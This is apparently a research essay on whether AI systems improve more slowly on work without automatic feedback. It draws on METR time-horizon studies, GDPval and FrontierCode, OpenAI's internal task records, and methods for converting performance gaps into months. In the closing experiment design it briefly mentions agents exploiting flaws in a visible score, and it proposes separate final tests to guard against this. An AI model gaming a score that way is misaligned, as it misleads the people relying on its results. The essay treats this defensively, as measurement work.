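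After the adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores from tests. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because they had only one chance to submit their work, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments, fix the problems and submit again. A benchmark with a scoring function wouldn't have given the models this feedback either, because it comes from a person.

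### METR's November 2026 update

Both grading studies used models that are now at least a year old. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for current models on METR's new set of tasks.

On tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The best public models reached a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on the new tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

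The doubling time is probably more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. METR (2026) had warned that many people overstate the precision of its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

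Another problem lowers the estimates. METR has usually timed only the people who succeeded, and on long tasks fewer than half did. They were probably quicker than those who failed, so long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which is the main remaining worry about the doubling time. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

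Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. Models did much worse on these. One task was designing an evaluation, as described in the first section. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The results on evaluation design are hard to interpret. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America reports both statements without reconciling them. The bar may be lower than what professional evaluation designers would find useful, or the two statements may cover different sets of models. The ratings had risen over the past year, so models were improving at this task as well.

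METR can calculate a doubling time for time horizons because it can state how many hours of human work a task takes. Ratings don't give a rate of improvement, because they rank performance without measuring how far apart the levels are. If AI systems move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, nobody can tell whether that is fast or slow compared with a tenfold rise in time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

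The philosophy task raises a further difficulty because there is no answer key for scoring an argument. METR had to compare models with people, and philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. Human verdicts define accuracy on such a task, so a model can be no more accurate than they are. A model that falls short may have worse judgment than the people or only different judgment. That distinction matters for a claim about capability, though it may not matter to an employer that wants an AI to share its researchers' taste.

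The contrast with the 27-hour figure is still large, and it also appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents on research tasks of only two to four hours.

### Benchmarks graded by people

Three other benchmarks replace a simple pass mark with something closer to the standard of a customer or colleague.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in a comparison by Anthropic. Leading models were already scoring 70% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, but the gap of more than 20 points doesn't show how much the stricter standard lowers scores, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and Cognition wrote FrontierCode for much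 stronger models. Measuring that effect would require grading the same changes with tests alone.

The version is also too new to show a trend. OpenAI included it in the launch charts for its latest models, and Zvi notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's top scores were similar on most of those charts.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience and produced a finished piece of work for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same field then compare the human version with an AI's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version is at least as good. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models:

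| Model | Released | At least as good as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% |

A rise from 39% to 83% in seven months is fast, and people decided who had won, so the need for a human judge doesn't by itself hold progress back. But GDPval's tasks are tidy, in METR's terms. The AI gets exact instructions on what to produce and the files it needs, and it doesn't have to find out what a client wants or respond when the client changes the request.

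Developers can train for a benchmark like this even without an automatic score, for instance by using checklists of what professionals look for. This may partly explain the quick rise. If it does, and the gains extend to work outside the benchmark, that would be a success for the substitutes described earlier. Outsiders can't easily track progress since then, because OpenAI's launch charts, as listed by Zvi, include what appears to be an internal second version of GDPval, whose scores nobody can compare with the original ones.

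The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, had very different results at almost the same time. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer almost 29 hours. People compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

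Since people graded both benchmarks, the grading can't explain why models scored so much better on GDPval. GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly produce text, slides or spreadsheets. Freelance projects often need several kinds of files that work together, and many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models were bad at inspecting. An agent that can't watch the animation it has made lacks feedback in a sense, but better perception would help it more than a score would. The launch result is also too old to describe the agents of late 2026.

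### Slower, or only lower?

A forecaster can use one fixed delay only if AI improves as fast on work that people judge as on scored tasks. The evidence is divided. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks, and GDPval scores rose about as quickly as those on most test-graded benchmarks. In METR's follow-up on merging, however, scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests. METR was much less sure of this difference in pace than of the difference in the scores themselves.

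Percentage points are a poor measure of pace, because the same improvement in a model produces different gains at different levels. The formula for the time horizon makes this clear. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), on a task that takes a person time t are

odds = (H / t)^b

where H is the time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When H doubles, the odds on every task rise by the same factor, 2^b, whether the task is easy or hard for the model. Suppose a year of progress triples the odds everywhere. A success rate of 50% rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points. A success rate of 10% rises to 25%, a gain of only 15. And a success rate of 90% rises to about 96%.

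Scores that start low will therefore seem to improve more slowly at first, even if the model improves at both kinds of work equally fast. Later, test-graded scores slow down as they approach 100%, and human-graded scores seem to catch up. METR's maintainers gave lower scores than the tests did, so this effect could account for some of the 10 points a year. Comparing odds instead of percentage points would be fairer, although it assumes that the same curve describes both kinds of grading.

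Rates of progress can also differ for reasons unrelated to grading. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, though programs graded both sets. The difference may arise because people underestimated how long the easy SWE-bench tasks would take an outsider. If doubling times on two automatically graded benchmarks can differ by a factor of two, then progress half as fast on a human-graded benchmark isn't strong evidence that human grading slows progress.

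It is well established that AI systems score lower on human-graded work, at least for models up to late 2025, but not that they improve more slowly on it. Slower improvement seems most likely on the judgment-heavy tasks in METR's latest update, because developers have the fewest substitutes for an automatic score there, but nobody has managed to measure the rate of improvement on those tasks.

### Which studies change the feedback?

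None of these studies gave the same agent the same tasks with and without a score. Some compared tasks that differ in many ways besides feedback, and others changed only the grader.

| Evidence | Agent's feedback | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Messiness analysis, Kwa and colleagues | Differs between tasks, with other features | Automatic throughout |
| 18 software tasks, METR | Identical | Tests, then METR's researchers |
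| METR's follow-up on merging | Identical | Tests, then maintainers |
| November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues | Differs between tasks, with other features | Automatic for some tasks, people for others |
| FrontierCode, GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Not compared | A maintainer's, professional's or client's standard |

The agent in METR's 18-task study did not see the tests, so its 38% success rate already reflects any loss from that. The fall from 38% to zero therefore measures only the effect of a stricter definition of success.

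## What do records from inside AI companies show?

AI companies can see how their agents perform on the work staff give them, including work that is unsuitable for benchmarks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of their records, and METR examined Anthropic's. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agents were reliable only on much shorter tasks than their benchmark results would imply. Missing feedback is one of several possible reasons for the gap.

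### How OpenAI measured success

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success (successes per failure) grew about 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

OpenAI had described its basic method in September. The tasks were whatever its researchers asked coding agents to do in their normal work. "Researchers" meant everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks if the outcome was uncertain or the agent couldn't find what OpenAI calls a ground truth outcome. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, but didn't specify how well that person would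 know the code. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI updated the method for its November figures, so some of these details may have changed.

The classifier is most likely to label an outcome uncertain when the work has no clear check, such as a suggested research direction. Because uncertain outcomes are left out, even these records of real work probably lean towards checkable tasks, though less than a benchmark does. Researchers also seem to delegate little of the least checkable work. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

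Many of the successes in the September data also depended on people. Over the previous six months, a researcher had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These interventions are feedback, though not automatic feedback, so those successes don't show that agents can do the tasks without it. The November figures cover tasks that agents complete on their own, so they are a better guide to what agents can do without that help.

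OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Such a change could greatly affect the agents' overall success rate. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and agents succeed at 79% of one and 25% of the other. If the easier kind grows from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved.

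Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But it also says researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. The net effect is unclear, though a doubling in seven months is probably too large to come mostly from a change in the mix of tasks.

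### Success by kind of work

OpenAI's results by kind of work don't show agents doing best on work that is easy to check, as we would expect if automatic feedback mainly determined how well they do. The table combines rates from OpenAI's November report with rates from ixbt.com and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last column is a rough judgment and not part of OpenAI's data.

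| Work | Success rate | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Wait and see whether the run had a problem |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Try the answer |
| Communication | 69% | Ask the reader |
| Analysis | 58% | Redo the calculations, then judge the interpretation |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Run it and test it |
| Launching training runs | 35% | See whether the run starts with the right settings |
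| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Run them, then ask an expert whether they are useful |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% | Run tests and time it |

Agents succeeded on serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, only about a third as often as on communication. On paper, serving code resembles the speed task in the first section because a program can test whether it works and measure its speed, whereas success at communication depends on what a reader needed to know.

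Success rates may differ between kinds of work because the tasks differ greatly in length, and agents fail more often at long tasks. METR found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. At that slope, a fall in the success rate from 79% to 25% corresponds to a task about 17 times as long. If monitoring a run typically meant 15 minutes of human work and changing the serving code meant four hours, length alone could account for the difference.

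Checks also reveal failures. When serving code breaks, it usually breaks visibly, and the classifier will find the evidence. A slightly misleading summary may go unnoticed, and the classifier could then count it as a success. Checkability would then push these numbers in opposite directions, by helping agents learn a skill and by making their mistakes easier to count. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

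Serving code may also be harder to check than it looks, because a change might have to run on many chips under realistic load before anyone knows whether it helped. A company's internal software is unlike any public code a model was trained on. OpenAI has not published enough to show how much either of these matters.

The low success rate for training and evaluation environments, 29%, fits the feedback account better. An environment is a set of tasks for a model to attempt, usually with a way of scoring the attempts, so this work overlaps with METR's evaluation-design task. Developers extend automatic feedback to new kinds of work by building more environments, and at this success rate, people still have to do much of the building.

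The evidence on choosing what to try, the least checkable part of research, comes from interviews instead of success rates. OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models still came mostly from people, ixbt.com reports. Those working on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure this would last.

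These are people's opinions of their own importance, so they deserve somewhat less weight. But they agree with METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks that depend on judgment.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used the company records to test what benchmarks predict. The comparison uses METR's 80% time horizon, which reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For more recent models, Naam estimated the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points.

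Naam then worked out the 80% horizon on real tasks. At OpenAI it was about 16 minutes, and the benchmark estimate was roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. Naam got an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google DeepMind from a similar chart the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The benchmark estimate there was roughly six hours, or 41 times as long. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The two companies' researchers delegate different tasks, so these figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies' models.

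Naam adjusted the figure taken directly from OpenAI's data up to 16 minutes because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and agents' tools sometimes fail. Naam says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

An adjustment of this kind is needed because a high success threshold is very sensitive to such failures. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which it can do only if the tasks are much shorter. With METR's usual slope, the impossible requests cut the 80% horizon by 55%, but the 50% horizon by only 23%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however capable the agent was. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, so comparing real work with benchmarks at the 80% threshold makes real work look worse than comparing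 them at 50% does.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough estimate of the 50% time horizon. Suppose typical tasks take 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer group. The time-horizon curve through both of October's success rates then has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours, or about 12 times as long, which is still a big difference but much smaller than 33-fold.

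The ratio shrinks because the curve for OpenAI's tasks is flatter than METR's. Its 80% horizon is about an eighth of its 50% horizon, compared with a fifth for METR's. One would expect a flatter curve if some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. The 80% horizon for OpenAI's tasks is therefore about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation doesn't adjust for impossible tasks and extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks it started from.

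### Is the difference growing?

Naam argues that the gap between benchmark estimates and performance on real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The same rough curve supports this, but how strongly depends on the success rate. Between March and October, the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages could explain that increase.

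Benchmark progress over the same seven months would imply nearly fourfold growth. OpenAI tracks its models with an internal version of the ECI, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com. At five points per doubling, that is one doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's measured rate. So agents at OpenAI improved more slowly on delegated work than on benchmarks, by a modest amount at 50% success and by a lot at 80%.

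Growth on delegated tasks may understate growth in ability. As agents get better, researchers trust them with vaguer and more awkward requests, even among requests of the same length, and this lowers the measured success rate. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same from one model to the next. To separate changes in ability from changes in the requests, OpenAI could save a sample of March's requests and run each new model on them, using the same classifier to judge the results.

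### Who the human times describe

The most important objection to the 33-fold ratio is that it may compare people who differ in how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people who were usually new to the code. If OpenAI's time estimates describe a researcher who knows the code well, a task rated at 16 minutes inside the company might take two or three hours on METR's scale.

Naam acknowledges this and puts the difference at up to tenfold. Dividing by ten leaves ratios of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. Dividing instead by the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers leaves ratios of about 2 to 8. Naam correctly concludes that a tenfold correction isn't enough to explain the original ratios. But it would explain most of them, in the sense that a factor of ten is much larger than the remaining factor of three or four.

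The full correction may not apply, for two reasons. METR designed most of its benchmark tasks to be self-contained, so knowing a particular project would help less with them than it helped the maintainers. And OpenAI's classifier may have estimated how long tasks would take an outsider, in which case the two sets of times are already comparable. Timing a few OpenAI researchers and a few outside contractors on the same sample of delegated tasks would be a fairly cheap way to test the second possibility.

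If insiders are always ten times faster than newcomers, the benchmark horizon in insiders' hours is a tenth of METR's figure, but its doubling time is the same. The LessWrong post *interpreting the metr time horizons post*, which came before Naam's comparison, raises the possibility that the factor isn't constant. Two tasks that take newcomers 10 and 20 minutes might differ by more than a factor of two for people who know the code well. METR's doubling times would then also need correcting, by an amount nobody has measured.

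The difference that remains after the correction reflects missing feedback, but also vague instructions, broken tools, the stricter standard of a colleague who has to use the result, and any error in estimating horizons from the ECI. These other factors would remain even if every agent had a perfectly accurate score to work from, so a forecaster who attributed the whole 33-fold difference to missing feedback would overestimate its effect.

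### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's, but it let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included benchmark results for three models that Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as better than anything the public had seen. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. On November 5, it reported that the pace on well-specified tasks was twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

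The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR's best guess, Infobae reports, was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal Slack polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

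The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The other companies report less acceleration. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 index points a year is only 17% above the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development.

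Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. According to Zvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on X that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a road map. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

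Even if the doubling is exactly right, it applies only to tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's index would look the same whether the pace of progress on other tasks had also doubled or had not changed. If the pace had not changed, progress on those tasks would be falling further behind every month while the company's headline measure of progress still looked good.

How Anthropic's researchers use AI doesn't resolve this. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. People can supply the judgment and leave the checkable parts to the model, so research can speed up even if the model's judgment doesn't improve. But if researchers still had to do half the work themselves at their old speed, AI could at most double the pace, even if it finished the other half instantly. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in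 algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

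## How can a performance difference be turned into months?

Experiments measure the effect of missing feedback as a lower score, a lower success rate or a shorter time horizon, but forecasters need to express it in months. They can divide the drop in score by the average monthly gain in score, look up when AI first got the lower result on tasks with feedback, or compare time horizons with and without feedback.

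### Dividing the loss by the pace of progress

The removal method runs one AI system on the same tasks with and without feedback and converts the loss in score like this:

gap = (score with feedback − score without it) / monthly gain in score

The monthly gain comes from the scores of successive models that all had the feedback.

On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the share of runs that passed rose from 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, or about 7.8 percentage points a month. Suppose METR hid the scoring function from Opus 4.6 and the model's pass rate fell to 38%. That loss of 59 points, divided by 7.8 points a month, would be a gap of about 7.5 months.

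This division treats every point as equally hard to gain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, and a large gain in score a small one. Suppose each year of progress triples a model's odds of success, so that success rates in successive years are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that drops from 50% to 10% without feedback has fallen back 24 months. But dividing its 40-point loss by the 25 points that models gain in the next year (from 50% to 75%) gives 19 months, and dividing by the 15 points they gain in the year after (from 75% to 90%) gives 32 months.

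*SimuVerity* (2026) describes a real removal experiment. In the benchmark, agents build models in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate machines and control systems. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on ten tasks, each from a different engineering field, with and without the ability to run simulations. In both conditions, the agent could build, inspect and compile its models. Without simulation, its overall score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and it did worse on all ten tasks.

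That 71-point loss probably overstates the usual effect. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent had done well with simulation, so some of its original scores may have been lucky. The agent also delivered a finished file in only 53% of runs without simulation, compared with 100% with it. An agent used to running simulations may get stuck when it can't, even on work it could have learned to do another way. The benchmark is only about two months old, so there isn't yet a trend for converting the loss into months.

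### Looking up the date

The look-back method avoids the division. It takes today's best result on tasks without feedback and finds when AI first got the same result on tasks with it:

gap = today's date − date of the same result with feedback

In the RE-Bench example, Opus 4.6 passes 38% of the time without the scoring function. GPT-5 had the same pass rate with the scoring function in August 2025, six months before Opus 4.6 came out, so the gap is six months. The removal method gave 7.5 months because it used the average pace of improvement over the whole year, which was slower than the pace in the second half.

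Looking up a date relies on higher scores usually meaning better models, but equal steps in score don't have to be equal steps in ability. The method also needs a long record of past results, and the gaps between models limit its precision. For example, if Opus 4.6 had passed 30% of the time without the scoring function, the matching date would be somewhere between April 2025 (o3, which passed 19% of the time) and August 2025 (GPT-5).

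Apart from the feedback, the two sets of tasks should also be equally hard. Running the same tasks under both conditions ensures this, but forecasters have usually had to compare different tasks. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used both the removal and look-back methods, with METR's messier and tidier tasks for the look-back.

### Comparing time horizons

If the time horizon doubles every D months, a ratio between two horizons is equivalent to a number of doublings, and so to a number of months:

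lag = D × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

The method needs two time horizons at the same success rate, human completion times from similar people, and a doubling time. An eightfold ratio between the horizons, for example, is three doublings.

Naam found a 33-fold ratio between benchmark horizons and horizons on OpenAI's internal work. That is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, or 35 months at its earlier doubling time of seven months. But if a factor of ten comes from how METR timed people, the remaining ratio of 3.3 corresponds to only about six months at the current doubling time.

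The table adds the rough 12-fold ratio between the 50% horizons on METR's tasks and OpenAI's.

| Horizon ratio | Doublings | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (80% success) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 (50% success) | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 3.3 (33 divided by ten) | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 (12 divided by ten) | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |

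Because the formula uses a logarithm, dividing any ratio by ten removes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current doubling time. If the full correction applies to the 50% horizons, almost no lag remains. The estimate therefore depends more on how the two groups of people were timed than on which success rate the forecaster chooses.

Human times can also differ because some people had AI assistance. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on another set of tasks from how long a median AI researcher would need without AI assistance. METR timed experienced contractors and let them use language models on RE-Bench, which would make the same tasks look shorter. A ratio between horizons from two such sources would partly measure the difference in AI assistance.

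If the human times for METR's tasks and for the other tasks are all twice as long as they should be, the ratio of the two horizons stays the same. Errors that affect only one horizon change the ratio, and they can be large. According to METR, a model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which adds or subtracts 3.6 months at the current doubling time. METR also estimates that only 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

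The choice of doubling time also matters, because the pace has changed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To estimate how long ago AI passed a level, a forecaster should use the average pace since then. METR's 50% horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, or 27-fold in 20 months. At that pace, a 33-fold ratio goes back about 21 months. This figure is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way, but the 35 months given by a seven-month doubling time is clearly too long for a look-back from late 2026, since that doubling time comes mostly from years when progress was slower.

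### When one kind of task improves faster

All of these calculations give a lag at one date. The simplest way to use it in a forecast is to assume that it stays constant, so that the horizon on tasks without feedback always equals the horizon that tasks with feedback had L months earlier:

horizon without feedback at time t = horizon with feedback at time t − L

This works if both horizons have the same doubling time. The ratio between them then stays constant, and so does the lag.

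Now suppose the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every Dc months and the horizon on other tasks every Dm months, where Dm is longer. Each month, the first gains 1/Dc doublings and the second gains 1/Dm. The difference between them grows by 1/Dc − 1/Dm doublings, and each doubling is worth Dc months of progress on checkable tasks. So the lag, measured by looking back, grows each month by

1 − Dc/Dm

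With doubling times of 3.6 and 7.2 months, the lag grows by half a month every month. The table shows what happens if the horizons start at 27 hours and about 8 hours, a ratio of 3.3.

| Months from now | Horizon with feedback | Horizon without feedback | How long ago checkable tasks were at the lower level | How long other tasks need to reach the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 8 hours | 6 months | 12 months |
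| 7.2 | 108 hours | 16 hours | 10 months | 20 months |
| 14.4 | 432 hours | 33 hours | 13 months | 27 months |

The last two columns differ because the same ratio takes twice as long to close at the slower pace. A look-back can only measure how long ago checkable tasks were at the lower level, but forecasters usually want to know how long the other tasks will take to catch up.

Assuming a fixed lag can then make a forecast badly wrong. In this example, checkable tasks reach a 432-hour horizon after 14.4 months. A forecaster who adds today's lag of six months would expect other tasks to reach it after about 21 months, but they take 41 months.

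OpenAI's records suggest a smaller difference in pace at 50% success. The horizon from a rough curve through its success rates doubled about every 5.1 months between March and October, while the horizon implied by its benchmark index doubled every 3.7 months. At those rates, the lag would grow by about a quarter of a month every month. The lag could also be constant if researchers gave their agents more awkward requests as the models improved.

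Past data are a weak guide to how either horizon will grow. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, closing a 33-fold gap takes about 15 months instead of 18. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, closing the gap takes more than 18 months.

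### Months of progress and calendar months

A month of progress is the amount that AI improved in an average month of some reference period. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, measured gaps in months at the 2024 rate. When progress speeds up, AI covers the same amount in less time:

calendar months = months of progress / speed relative to the reference period

A gap that takes 18 months to close at the old rate of progress takes nine months at twice that rate. If progress instead speeds up steadily over a year, from the old rate to twice that rate, it averages 1.5 times the old rate, so the gap takes 12 months to close.

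METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. A gap of 18 months at the old rate would take 12 calendar months with a speed-up of 1.5 times and a little over six with 2.8 times.

Forecasters can easily count a speed-up twice. The 33-fold ratio is about five doublings, which take 35 months at the older rate and 18 months at today's faster rate. A forecaster can roughly halve the 35 months to allow for faster progress, but the 18 months already allows for it, so halving that to nine would be a mistake.

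Dividing by the speed-up also assumes that AI progress has sped up as much on work without automatic feedback as on work with it. We can't confirm that from METR's figures for Anthropic. If horizons on work without feedback still double only every seven months, AI needs the full 35 calendar months to close a 33-fold gap, however fast it improves on work with feedback.

### People also need feedback

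A programmer who can't time a program has to guess which changes made it faster, just as an AI agent does. Human performance therefore drops too, and a forecaster who counts only the drop in AI performance will overestimate how far AI has fallen behind people.

Suppose an AI and a group of experts each succeed on 60% of tasks when they can see a score. Without the score, the AI succeeds on 30% and the experts on 45%. The AI's odds of success have fallen 3.5-fold, which equals about 14 months of progress if its odds triple every year. But the experts' odds have also fallen, by 1.8-fold, so the AI's odds have fallen 1.9-fold relative to theirs, which equals about seven months.

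Working without a score can slow people down too. Time horizons account for this only if the people were timed under the same conditions as the AI. Suppose an AI working without a score succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours with a score and three hours without one. Compared with people who also lack a score, its horizon is three hours. Using the two-hour figure would make the AI look further behind than it is.

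The comparison with people is right for predicting when AI will outperform researchers on unscored work. The raw drop in AI's performance matters for predicting when AI can finish a particular project alone, because the project is no easier for AI if people would struggle with it too.

Nobody seems to have measured how much performance people lose without a score. On RE-Bench, people checked their scores far less often than agents did, so they might lose less than agents, though each check may have mattered more to them.

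People also fail more often as tasks get longer, and a fixed 50% or 80% success threshold doesn't account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. METR has generally given little weight to its human success rates, so the 1.9-month figure is uncertain. It also can't be used to convert Naam's 33-fold ratio into months, because that ratio compares horizons at a fixed 80% success rate.

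### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The cleanest experiment would give the same tasks to people and to several generations of AI models, and randomly choose the attempts in which they can see a score while working. Tasks like those in RE-Bench would work well because their scores give credit for partial progress. Experimenters should grade every attempt with separate final tests, so that exploiting flaws in the visible score doesn't improve the final grade.

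Everything else would have to stay the same. For testing one component of an agent at a time, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving both groups the same model, instructions, stopping conditions and tasks, and analysing the results in pairs. If the token budget also changes, for example, the difference in results can't be attributed to the component alone. Even a tool's description uses up tokens before an agent starts work. Both groups would also need the same number of attempts.

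Removing feedback completely can be difficult. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) tested how much agents gained from a shared record of earlier trials and their scores. To remove the record, the researchers had to leave it out of the agents' instructions and also block access to the shared files, because in one run with the record available, 57.9% of the agents' commands with identifiable targets were directed at those files. The agents still received the best code so far and its score, because they needed something to edit.

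In a speed task, an agent without the official timer could write its own. The experiment could therefore let some agents build their own checks and prevent others from running the code at all. It could also limit some agents to three checks an hour, about as many as the RE-Bench experts made.

Researchers could convert a performance difference into months by testing several generations of models and comparing their release dates. If the newest model did as well without a score as a model released eight months earlier did with one, the gap would be eight months. Repeating the comparison with older models would show whether the gap had grown. Researchers could do this now instead of waiting years, if developers still made the old models available.

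The main expense would be people's time. A person's first attempt at a task would affect their second, so each person would do some tasks with a score and others without. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant fall in their success rate from 60% to 45% would require about 170 attempts under each condition. With eight-hour tasks, that is about 2,700 hours of skilled work, or well over a year for one person.

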